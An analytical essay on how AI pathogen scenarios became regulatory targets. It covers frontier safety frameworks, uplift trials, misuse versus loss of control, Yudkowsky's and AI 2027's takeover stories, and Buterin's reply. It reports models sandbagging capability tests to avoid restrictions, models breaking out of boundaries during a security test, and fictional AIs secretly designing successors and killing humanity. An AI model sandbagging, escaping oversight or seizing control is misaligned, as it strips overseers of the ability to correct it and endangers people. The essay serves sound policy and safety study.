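# How Catastrophe Examples Become Regulatory Targets in AI Policy

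## The pathogen scenario and the question it raises for policy

Since 2023, companies and governments have written rules for the most capable AI models, and many of these rules mention biological weapons. AI safety advocates were already using the pathogen scenario, in which AI causes mass death through an engineered disease, to show what a very capable AI could do to people or help people do to one another. The scenario now also describes something that developers test for, report on and try to prevent.

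*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), an essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that every safety framework leading developers had published by July 2025 made some reference to biological risk. This is puzzling at first sight, because the models are mostly large language models, which learn from general text and can draft a contract, fix a program or explain how a virus works. Developers did not design them for biology, whereas Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. Anthropic grants that the priority is not intuitive, since a generalist model could help with plenty of other crimes, but defends it by pointing to how bad an epidemic could be and how far the practical barriers have fallen.

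Even a passing mention would count as "some reference." *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve frameworks and shows slightly less agreement. Eleven list biological weapons, or a wider category that includes them, among the threats they cover. The exception is the framework of Cohere, which sells AI to businesses and focuses more on malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Eleven out of twelve is still a lot of agreement for an industry whose products have so many different uses.

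All of this happened within about two years. The first company framework appeared in September 2023. A month later, a White House executive order on AI, since revoked, directed federal agencies to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, including biological ones (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*). In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. In September 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish them.

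### The vocabulary of the rules

A frontier model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the best in existence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in roughly this sense. The frontier therefore moves whenever someone releases a better model, but lawmakers have to say in advance which models a rule covers. They usually deal with this by counting training compute, the number of arithmetic operations computers perform while a model learns.

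California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take about 116 days. The threshold measures the size of a training run, which is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. It serves as a scope trigger, the condition that decides which models or developers a rule covers. Concern about biology has already lowered one such threshold. Under the 2023 executive order, as Pannu and colleagues note, developers of models trained mainly on biological sequence data had to report any that used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the California figure.

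CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Officials treat the four as one category because each could harm very large numbers of people. The category doesn't separate transmissible agents from non-transmissible ones, a difference that matters for pathogen scenarios. Toxins and non-transmissible germs can kill many people, but they harm only those exposed to the release, whereas a transmissible disease keeps infecting new people afterward.

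An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are simple multiple-choice tests that a computer marks. In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to elicit harmful behaviour from the model being tested. The most expensive kind of evaluation is a randomised trial in which only some participants are given the model. Such a trial measures uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have.

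Anthropic ran several trials of this sort. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and no weapon work took place. The people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. An earlier pilot in a real laboratory, with eight people and basic procedures, had found no sign of uplift from an older Claude model. The two results are compatible because writing a plan is a different task from laboratory work, and the models also differed. An uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing the task, the participants and the baseline. Anthropic used the internet as its baseline, whereas OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021, which stays fixed as ordinary search tools improve.

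Researchers mostly cannot measure the real task directly. Bengio and colleagues explain that studying actual weapons work could break national security law or the treaties that ban such weapons, so researchers substitute harmless procedures of similar difficulty. Someone then has to judge how well skill at the harmless procedures predicts skill at the harmful ones.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. A safety framework is the document in which a company sets out how it will find and manage severe risks. Most frameworks contain thresholds, the evaluations that show whether a model is near them, and the measures that follow if it is. In practice, developers have often been unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because its tests could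 no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make CBRN weapons, though it had not shown that the model would. Several other developers took similar precautions that year.

### A person with an AI, and an AI alone

In the more familiar pathogen scenario, a person wants to cause an epidemic and an AI model helps. This is misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Most security officials have this version in mind. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, both AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major attack of this kind as a credible concern.

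In the other scenario, an AI system makes the weapon without a malicious person directing it, because doing so serves a goal that its operators never intended it to have. This is an extreme case of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps both scenarios step by step. In the misuse case, the danger comes from a model with CBRN capabilities, a person supplies the intent, and the harm begins when that person releases the biological agent. For an AI acting alone, Chin borrows a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, creates bioweapons, builds drones and wipes out humanity. The two scenarios involve the same weapon but differ in the actor, the motive and the point at which anyone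 could intervene.

Defenders against misuse can limit what a person gets from the model or limit the person's access to materials. Bengio and colleagues list the options. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, exclude pathogen data from its training, or restrict who gets access. Outside the model, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) adds broader checks on the identity of AI services' customers. Nearly all the measures aimed at the model assume that it is a tool and that the threat comes from the person using it.

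If the harmful plan comes from the AI system itself, there may be no customer to check and no request to refuse. Bengio and colleagues argue that a severe loss of control would require three things together: capabilities that could undermine human oversight, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. To address these conditions, researchers can look inside a model for signs of goals its developers did not intend, monitor the reasoning it writes out before acting, or limit what it may do without permission. Chin places the most emphasis on acting earlier, by halting development as models approach dangerous levels of skill at automating AI research.

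Loss of control also requires different tests from misuse. A misuse evaluation mostly measures what a model can do for a user who wants its help. An evaluation for loss of control must also measure what the model would do unprompted, and the model may detect that it is being tested. In some experiments described by Bengio and colleagues, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A model could therefore legitimately pass its misuse evaluation by refusing every question about dangerous biology, while its developer still knew very little about how it would behave with access to a laboratory and no supervision.

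The separation is not complete. Screening DNA orders would obstruct an AI system trying to buy materials just as it would a person, and an early-warning network for disease works the same way whoever started the outbreak. OpenAI's highest threshold for biology also covers an in-between case, a model that, once connected to the right equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish "without human intervention". A person might still have ordered this automated work, in which case the problem is misuse by someone who no longer needs laboratory skills.

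Experts disagree about how seriously to take the AI-alone version. Bengio and colleagues report that some find human extinction from loss of control plausible, while others think the necessary capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 they judged that the systems of the day could not cause this scenario. By December Microsoft was writing of "the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months", and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that broke out of their intended boundaries during an internal security test. Those events make it harder to treat unwanted autonomous action as hypothetical. But Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean a system that people cannot stop, or can stop only at enormous cost, and the events fall far short of that.

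### The general capability concern

Both versions of the pathogen scenario reflect a broader worry, the general capability concern, which is that a sufficiently capable AI system could cause a catastrophe, or help people cause one, by many routes. Nobody has listed some of those routes, and a system more capable than the people guarding against it may find them first. Closing any single route, including an engineered disease, or showing that it would not work, therefore does not remove the danger.

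This statement depends on AI systems becoming capable enough and on people failing to direct or contain them, and a critic can reject either premise. It does not mention biology or depend on whether a novice with a chatbot can manage difficult laboratory work, a question central to much of the argument over misuse.

Such generality is hard for an official to act on. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically do not specify the physical means by which the catastrophe would happen. They present it as the default result of building a superintelligence, given certain assumptions about how goal-directed systems behave. Someone who accepts those assumptions may see no need to name a weapon, but an agency writing a test on a deadline needs a task for the model to attempt and a score that counts as dangerous. A pathogen scenario provides both, at least for the biological route.

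### What the rules might have done

Did naming the pathogen scenario in the existing rules cover the general concern about AI capabilities, replace that concern, or address a separate danger that deserved rules anyway?

A policy built around pathogens could also cover other routes to catastrophe if its biological tests detect general capability, or if the safeguards they trigger also protect against those routes. There is some reason to expect the second. Most of the frameworks that METR compares require better protection against theft when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, and this protection helps no matter what a thief would use the model for. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't protect against other routes.

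If the pathogen example replaced the general problem of dangerous capabilities in policy, a developer would run its biological evaluations, install its filters and satisfy its regulator while the same model acquired another dangerous ability that no rule required anyone to look for. To show that this has happened, a critic would have to find attention, money or legal duties that went to the example and would otherwise have gone to the general problem. Counting how often the word "biological" appears in policy texts would not be enough.

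Many biosecurity specialists would see the pathogen scenario as a risk in its own right, not as an example of a larger one. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action on AI and biology before a crisis, a case that does not depend on belief in superintelligence. In Europe, providers of the riskiest general-purpose models must already assess and mitigate biological risks, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* criticises the resulting evaluations as hard to compare across companies. On that view, the biological rules are still too loose to serve their purpose. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), opens by warning that AI could help someone develop biological weapons, then asks for a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction,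 cyberattacks and loss of control, evidently without treating them as competing priorities.

Biosecurity has been through a smaller version of the same argument. For decades, rules on dangerous research relied on lists of named pathogens, which made the rules easy to follow. Pannu and colleagues warn that such lists adapt badly to new technology and can create a false sense of security, so they want evaluations of AI models to test for dangerous capabilities instead of knowledge about particular pathogens. But they also want evaluators to start with capabilities that could cause a pandemic, because nobody can test for every conceivable misuse and pandemics do the most damage. Whether focusing on this one kind of catastrophe is too narrow depends on what the rule is for. The focus may be precise enough to stop a person who wants to start an epidemic, but of little use against an AI system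 that could cause a catastrophe another way.

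## Illustration, lower bound and load-bearing step

Whether a rule about pathogens misses its purpose depends partly on the role of the pathogen scenario in the argument behind the rule. A catastrophe scenario can have at least four roles in an argument, and people can easily shift from one to another without noticing.

Suppose a locksmith tells a family that a burglar could get into their house, and mentions the kitchen window. If the locksmith could equally have mentioned the cellar door, the window is an illustrative example. It helps the family picture the claim but adds no evidence for it. If the locksmith then climbs in through the window, it becomes a lower bound, because it shows that a burglar can do at least this much, and a better burglar can presumably do more. If bricks cover every other opening, the window is a load-bearing step in the argument, and a good lock on it makes the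 house safe. The locksmith might also predict that someone will break in through the window this winter, which is a forecast the family can check in spring.

Nobody can settle the matter by direct trial in the AI case, but a removal test helps to identify the role an example plays. Suppose biologists proved that no person and no AI system could cause mass death through an engineered disease. The test is to remove every sentence that relies on the disease and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it follows as well as before, the disease was an illustration. If it follows with less support, the disease was a lower bound. If it no longer follows, the disease was a load-bearing step. A forecast that included the disease would be wrong on that point, though the rest of it could still come true.

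The result depends on which conclusion one tests. The claim that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone may hold without the pathogen example, but the recommendation that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders does not, which is fine because that recommendation is about pathogens. An example's role can also change when someone reuses it for a new purpose, as Holden Karnofsky did when he used biological weapons to explain company commitments.

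The reason the route turned out to be impossible also matters. A quirk of viruses would not affect any other route. But if the reason were that no amount of intelligence can replace years of slow experiments, many other new weapons would be less plausible too, and the general capability concern would lose more than one example.

### Yudkowsky's mail-order story

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned about superintelligent AI since the 2000s. In a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI system that thinks a million times faster than people but has no hands. It orders custom-made biological molecules by mail and gets someone to mix them, which produces a tiny machine that can build better machines. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week. He stressed that this was only a scenario he had come up with himself, and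 that he might well find a better plan if he had the roughly 19,000 years of thinking that a week amounts to at that speed.

His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* tells much the same story (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as versatile as a human mind), but this time he called it his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful intelligence would kill everyone. In both versions, the mail-order biology is a way to make nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules, and not an engineered disease. Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology because engineers had already analysed what physics should allow there.

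Other people have replaced the self-replicating machines in Yudkowsky's example with a disease. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), the economist Noah Smith quotes the passage and remarks that a "doomsday virus" would probably be easier to make than the machines. The example is easy to change because Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of weapon. In most of his 2022 essay, he argues that developers must get a dangerous system's goals right on the first critical try, since a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again.

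Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) states the core argument without a pathogen example. It argues that AI systems will probably far exceed human ability in science and engineering, which would give them a decisive advantage, and that developers don't know how to aim such systems at the goals they intend. It adds that a system with almost any other ambitious goal would have reason to gather resources and remove threats, including people.

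The argument passes the removal test, but it loses some support. "Decisive advantage" assumes that some workable route leads from thinking very well to controlling the physical world. The argument depends on that assumption, and the mail-order story is meant to support it. If the story failed, the assumption would need other support. Yudkowsky's label, "lower bound", is therefore accurate, and it commits him to more than "illustration" would, because a lower bound has to be possible.

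Critics have also challenged the details. Yudkowsky wrote that losing to such a system might look like everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that an AI system that did this to a society like today's would probably doom itself as well. Smith explains that it would first need to control mining, chip factories and robot manufacturing so that it could keep itself running without people. This is a strong objection to the idea of sudden death next year, but a weaker one to the general claim, since a system could wait until it had the factories.

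Without the virus, Smith himself would still have a list of dangers but much less reason for alarm. AI-assisted bioterrorism is at the top of his list and, he writes, keeps him up at night. He ranks other routes lower because robots are still too crude to replace people, and if AI-written software shut down the world's farm machinery, a competing company's AI could probably repair it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost every AI leader its reporters ask in private says a killer pathogen is the risk that worries them most, although Axios calls the scenario plausible, not likely.

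### A forecast that ends in a bioweapon

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and wrote their best guess about the coming years in dated episodes. They were concrete because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague.

In the darker of the two endings, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research. One of the resulting systems secretly designs its successor to serve its own goals, and the successor wins the trust of the company and the US government by being very useful. AI 2027 gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a chance of keeping control. In 2029 the leading American and Chinese systems, neither of which has the goals its developers intended, agree on a joint replacement called Consensus-1.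 With human permission, it keeps filling the world with robots and factories until mid-2030, when it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to find the survivors.

People lose control about two and a half years before the disease appears. If biological weapons turned out to be impossible, Consensus-1 would need another weapon for the last episode, and it could use the armies of drones it has by then. The load-bearing steps come earlier. AI research has to speed up enormously, the developers' safety training has to fail without the developers being sure that it has, and officials have to hand over power anyway.

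The authors' treatment of persuasion resembles Yudkowsky's lower bound. They suspect a superintelligence might be able to talk people into almost anything, but they expected readers to scoff at that, so their AI system uses only ordinary lobbying and office politics, though it is very good at both. A reader can accept the plot without accepting the stronger claim. Critics noticed that the authors didn't take the same care with the biological weapons.

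By late 2027 in the plot, the public remembers earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons that have not come true, so people also dismiss the newer warnings about loss of control. This is awkward for anyone who relies on the pathogen scenario to persuade people.

Forecasters can be wrong in public and then revise. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as fully automated when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's policy advice also passes the removal test, because none of the measures it proposes concerns biology. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies,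 and spreading power among more companies and countries.

### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made the most detailed criticism of the ending. Most critics had disputed the dates. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, instead asked why nobody has better protection against disease in a world that has cured cancer by 2029. He thinks *AI 2027* lets the leading AI system's destructive powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are.

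Buterin's main proposals are cleaner indoor air, tests that quickly detect infection, constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses, and ways to strengthen the immune system. To show what these might achieve together, he uses the basic reproduction number, the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if the number stays below one. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest immune boost by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. Common estimates for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, run from 12 to 18, so its number would fall to between about 0.7 and 1.

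The three factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures don't overlap and that nearly everyone adopts them. Buterin accepts that a biological war waged by an AI system would still be extremely dangerous, but he argues that an AI system already in a strong position might not attack if there were a good chance of even partial failure.

Buterin also considers threats other than biological ones. His defences work only if the AI system doesn't control local security forces, can't hack everyone's protective equipment, and can't persuade people that they need no protection. He argues that defenders with strong AI tools of their own could hold out against hacking and persuasion too. He therefore treats the bioweapon as one example, and attacks the broader assumption that the most capable AI system can easily dispose of everyone else, whatever means it uses.

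Buterin's recommendations retain much of the general concern. He still wants to slow down superintelligence, supports work on making AI systems behave well, and favours openness rules for AI companies. But he gives up the idea that safety means getting one well-behaved AI system far ahead of all the others, because he thinks a large lead makes defence hopeless.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments on his repost of the essay (Kokotajlo, 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). He conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario and that a rival, friendly AI system could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, but he doubted that such a rival would exist. By 2029 in the scenario, the two leading projects have absorbed or crushed their competitors, so anyone who wants better air filters has to ask the same AI systems that are planning the attack. Those systems could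 fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them.

Tom Davidson, another commenter, was more hopeful. He suggested that staff at the leading company could ask human experts for their fifty best ideas for defence and see whether the AI system had suspiciously missed any. He added that if an attacker needs years to build physical infrastructure, a defender who is six months behind may not be in much trouble. Lukas Finnveden worried that several AI systems, all with unintended goals, might cooperate against people and divide the gains. By this point the argument had moved from disease to how close the second-best AI system would be to the best, and whose side it would be on.

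Abram Demski gave the broadest answer. He said that whatever method a superintelligence chose would be "probably better than any specific plan we can come up with." Another commenter, Cody Albert, thought that the authors had picked a bioweapon because it is easy to imagine, and that nobody can be expected to predict a superintelligence's real method.

Demski's answer has some merit. A beginner playing a champion chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of its moves. But that confidence rests on many previous games, and on the fact that more skill keeps helping in chess. At noughts and crosses, the same program could only draw against a careful child. Demski's answer works if taking over the world is like chess. Buterin in effect argues that good defences would make it more like noughts and crosses, so replying that a superintelligence would think of something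 better assumes the point in dispute.

### The communicator's dilemma

When a warning about the general danger is vague, listeners ask how exactly it would happen. But if the speaker answers by naming a pathogen, a critic can explain what is wrong with that example, and many listeners will conclude that the danger has gone away.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes three "persuasion paradoxes." First, the best way to convince people that a technology could end humanity is to describe in detail how it would happen, but a truly convincing description would also be a set of instructions. Second, a strong warning makes people act, so it may prevent the disaster it predicts. Third, any route to catastrophe that a person can describe in full doesn't need superhuman intelligence, so it can't show what superhuman intelligence would add. Nielsen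 quotes an AI investor who complained that pessimists never explain in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen sympathises, but thinks people should be glad of the vagueness.

Two years later he put a biological scenario near the start of a talk anyway. In Nielsen (2025), *ASI existential risk*, a member of a doomsday cult asks an artificial superintelligence (ASI) for help in starting a pandemic. Nielsen says the scenario is "not intended to convince anyone" and that he is using it to show how these arguments usually go. He then raises the usual objections and responds to them. To the objection that developers will train their models to refuse, he replies that others can remove the training cheaply or build models without it. To the objection that nobody really wants the world to end, he cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s.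 The objection he respects most is that governments and other institutions will deal with problems as they come up, as they usually have. He expects that to work for a while and then to fail if AI capabilities grow faster than institutions can adapt.

Nielsen then turns from the virus to the deeper question of whether there is any "recipe for ruin," a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most or all of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that such a technology exists. Nielsen mentions simple nuclear weapons as another candidate. His argument would still hold without the virus example, but it would fail if someone proved that there are no recipes for ruin. He admits that he can't prove there are any, and describes a long exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects who thinks it extremely unlikely.

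Nielsen complains that many sceptics only look for "minor holes that can justify dismissal." He is nearly as critical of writers on his own side, whom he often finds overconfident and prone to mistaking a good story for a fact. He also thinks advocates chose the wrong lead example. They talk so much about AI systems escaping human control that people who find this far-fetched tend to dismiss the whole subject, including the danger of humans misusing the same systems. An advocate may offer a scenario as one example among many, but an audience can still think the whole argument depends on it.

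### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

Adding detail to a story usually makes it more convincing but can't make it more probable. The probability that two events A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. The second number can't be more than 1, so the result can't be more than the probability of A alone. Judging the combination likelier than one of its parts is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named in 1983. They had asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Forecasters gave a higher estimate when the question also included a Soviet invasion of Poland as the trigger. The added condition made the event less likely, but it made the break easier to imagine by supplying a cause.

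To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system causes a global catastrophe by some date. If it does, there is a 30% chance that it uses an engineered disease. If it uses a disease, there is a 50% chance that it releases it in several cities at once, and in that case a 40% chance that drones hunt down the survivors. The probability of the full story is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.6%. Readers of the story may well feel that the danger is greater than 10%. If they then learn that the disease couldn't work, they may feel that the danger has vanished, but it has fallen by at most 3 of the 10 percentage points, and by less if the AI system would have used something else.

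Sceptics use the same arithmetic against the general claim. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and each has an 80% chance of doing so once the earlier ones have, the chance of catastrophe is only about 33%. Bensinger replies that the probabilities to multiply are those of the things survival requires. He quotes Jack Rabuck, who had listened to a long interview with Yudkowsky and noticed that the interviewer thought every step in a chain had to happen for humans to go extinct, while Yudkowsky thought every step had to happen for them to survive. If survival needs five things to go right, and each has an 80% chance of doing so once the earlier ones have, the chance of survival is about 33%.

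Multiplication can't settle their disagreement, which is about how many alternatives there are at each link. Listing another pathogen scenario provides little evidence about that. Bensinger does give a reason for his view. He thinks any one of several advantages, such as speed, mathematical skill or the ability to run on more hardware, would be enough to carry AI systems far past human scientists, so they would stay near the human level for long only by coincidence.

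### What could count against the general claim

If every failed example was only an illustration, the claim it illustrated can start to look unfalsifiable. Rabuck, who defends Yudkowsky, accepts that knowing the end point doesn't let anyone predict the path. This makes such a general claim even harder for officials to act on, because they have nothing to check along the way.

Failed examples should count as evidence. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to the view that a superintelligence can usually get past well-prepared defenders, and 50% to the view that the defenders usually hold. Suppose also that a route proposed by people has a 60% chance of surviving expert scrutiny if the first view is right and a 10% chance if the second is. Experts then examine three separate routes, and all three fail. The probability of that result is 0.4³, about 6%, under the first view and 0.9³, about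 73%, under the second. The probability of the first view should therefore fall from 50% to about 8%.

Demski would dispute the 60%. If people are bad at guessing what a superintelligence would do, most of their ideas will fail on either view. If the chance of surviving scrutiny is 20% instead, three failures lower the probability of the first view only from 50% to 41%. That position is consistent, but it also weakens the evidence from a success. A single route that held up would raise the first view to 67%, rather than the 86% given by the original numbers. So if refuting the pathogen scenario proves very little, a convincing pathogen scenario also proves less than it seems to.

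Better evidence would test the load-bearing steps directly. Bensinger predicts that AI systems will shoot past human scientists without lingering near their level, so many years near that level would count against his prediction. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen expects a superintelligence to do best where people already have accurate theories and can get far by thinking, and to gain less in fields like medicine, where progress depends on learning about living bodies by experiment. Successes in mathematics would therefore leave open whether experiments slow an AI system down as much as they slow people down. A reliable way to inspect a system and see what it is aiming at would also weaken Bensinger's case, since he names the lack of one among his reasons for pessimism.

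Observers can also track the balance between attack and defence. Buterin argues that if vast numbers of superintelligent systems can't rid critical software of dangerous flaws, then superintelligence is much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes, and if they can, defenders will be much safer. This leaves out the case where attackers have such systems long before defenders do, which would weaken his argument. Yudkowsky proposed a test of this in the discussion of Buterin's essay. If defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead of harmful AI, he asked, where is the system that talks people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots, and why did nobody build it beforehand? One missing product doesn't prove much, but observers can ask the same question about each new harm, and a series of defences that arrived in time would be evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

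Several years without an epidemic would be harder to interpret because of Nielsen's paradox about warnings that work. If governments had screened DNA orders and cleaned indoor air during those years, the lack of an epidemic would not show whether the danger had been exaggerated or the precautions had worked.

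## How pathogen scenarios reached lawmakers, and why this danger was chosen

The disputes over Yudkowsky's mail-order story and the ending of *AI 2027* took place mostly among people who already followed AI closely. Lawmakers learned of the pathogen scenario from a handful of scientists and company leaders, who in 2022 and 2023 demonstrated how existing AI systems could help someone planning an attack and left their audiences to imagine what better systems might do. Because these warnings were about misuse, people could take them seriously without believing in superintelligence.

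### From a drug company to the White House

The earliest demonstration involved toxic chemicals rather than pathogens. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* describes Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference series Switzerland has run since 2014, where scientists, companies and policymakers consider whether advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. The organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to search for medicines, to talk about how someone might misuse its tools. The company's scientists said they had never considered this. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), they then had their software look for toxic molecules, which it normally avoids. Within hours it had listed about 40,000, including a known nerve agent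 and others that looked even more poisonous.

Nobody made any of the molecules, so the list shows only what the software predicted. The scientists wanted to warn their own field. They wanted conferences to discuss misuse, universities to teach students about it, and developers to keep some control over who could run their models. Their work did not concern chatbots, and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.

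Two years later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cited the exercise in a policy paper. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) argues that the US should require developers to test general-purpose AI systems for their usefulness in making chemical weapons. Chaudhry and Klein overstate the result when they write that the software "could generate thousands of novel chemical weapons", since it produced a list of molecules, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work. To extend the concern from a drug company's specialised software to chatbots, they argue that a chatbot could help with other stages, such as obtaining materials, but the Swiss exercise is no evidence for that.

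Demonstrations with chatbots began in the spring of 2023. That April, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small black box of a dozen test tubes to a briefing for White House officials. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the tubes held ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given Casagrande the recipe. Bloomberg's podcast about the briefing, *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, calls it a stunt and reports that it alarmed the officials.

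That is easy to understand, because these officials could look at the tubes, whereas readers of a paper on model capabilities have to trust a graph. But the man holding the box was an expert who could tell a good answer from a bad one, and much of the difficulty lies in the condition "if assembled correctly". The box was evidence that a chatbot could give an expert a usable recipe, but it did not show whether a chatbot would help a novice more than a search engine would. Uplift studies later tried to measure that difference.

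Two months after the briefing, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise that did use novices. In a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), three groups of three or four people without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and gave advice about obtaining them, mostly without objection. Soice and colleagues wanted independent experts to test new models before release, DNA companies to screen every order, and AI developers to leave the most dangerous biology papers out of their training data. They estimated that removing under 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all the risk.

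Soice and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their work, calling it "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". No group used a search engine alone, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. The researchers judged that none of the four pathogens was especially likely to cause one, and they conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. Later accounts left out most of these qualifications. Chaudhry and Klein wrote that "an experiment conducted at MIT demonstrated" what the chatbots could do. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, instead understates the exercise by calling it a thought experiment, although the students did question the chatbots.

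### Amodei's three kinds of risk

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he sorted AI risks by when they would arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, were already present. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science that people could use it to cause large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". Long-term risks would come from systems autonomous enough to escape human control, and at the extreme included a threat to all of humanity.

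He spent most of his time on the medium term. Anthropic had spent six months studying whether its models could supply the specialised knowledge that someone would need for a biological attack and couldn't find in textbooks or on Google. Models at the time could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". But a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two or three years unless developers added safeguards.

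The senators heard a modest finding about 2023 and a much more alarming forecast about 2025 or 2026. The forecast depended on extrapolation, which Amodei supported by citing general growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. He gave the senators no trend line for biology and only a coarse summary of the findings, though he offered to brief them privately. Withholding the details was reasonable, but the public had to trust a company with a stake in the outcome for the central evidence.

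The same people were behind more than one of the warnings. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (2023), Casagrande told Senator Chuck Schumer's forum on AI that his firm, Gryphon Scientific, had worked with chatbot developers since February 2023. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reports that Anthropic hired Gryphon to spend more than 150 hours testing Claude. An official who saw Casagrande's test tubes in April and read Amodei's testimony in July might have counted them as two independent warnings, though both probably drew on much of the same work.

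Amodei also explained why he was steering the senators toward biology. He wrote that long-term risks were so "abstract and distant" that policymakers would find them hard to approach, and that it might be best to address them indirectly, through "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". He regarded biological misuse as a real and separate danger, not just an illustration, but he also expected rules about it to prepare governments for the larger problem.

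His recommendations followed the same order. He said tests for the misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials "should have top priority", and that developers "could" add tests for a system's capacity to escape control. He also wanted a framework to cover as many other risks as possible, and warned that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. A lawmaker with limited time could easily adopt the misuse tests and leave the rest for later.

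### What the official texts took up

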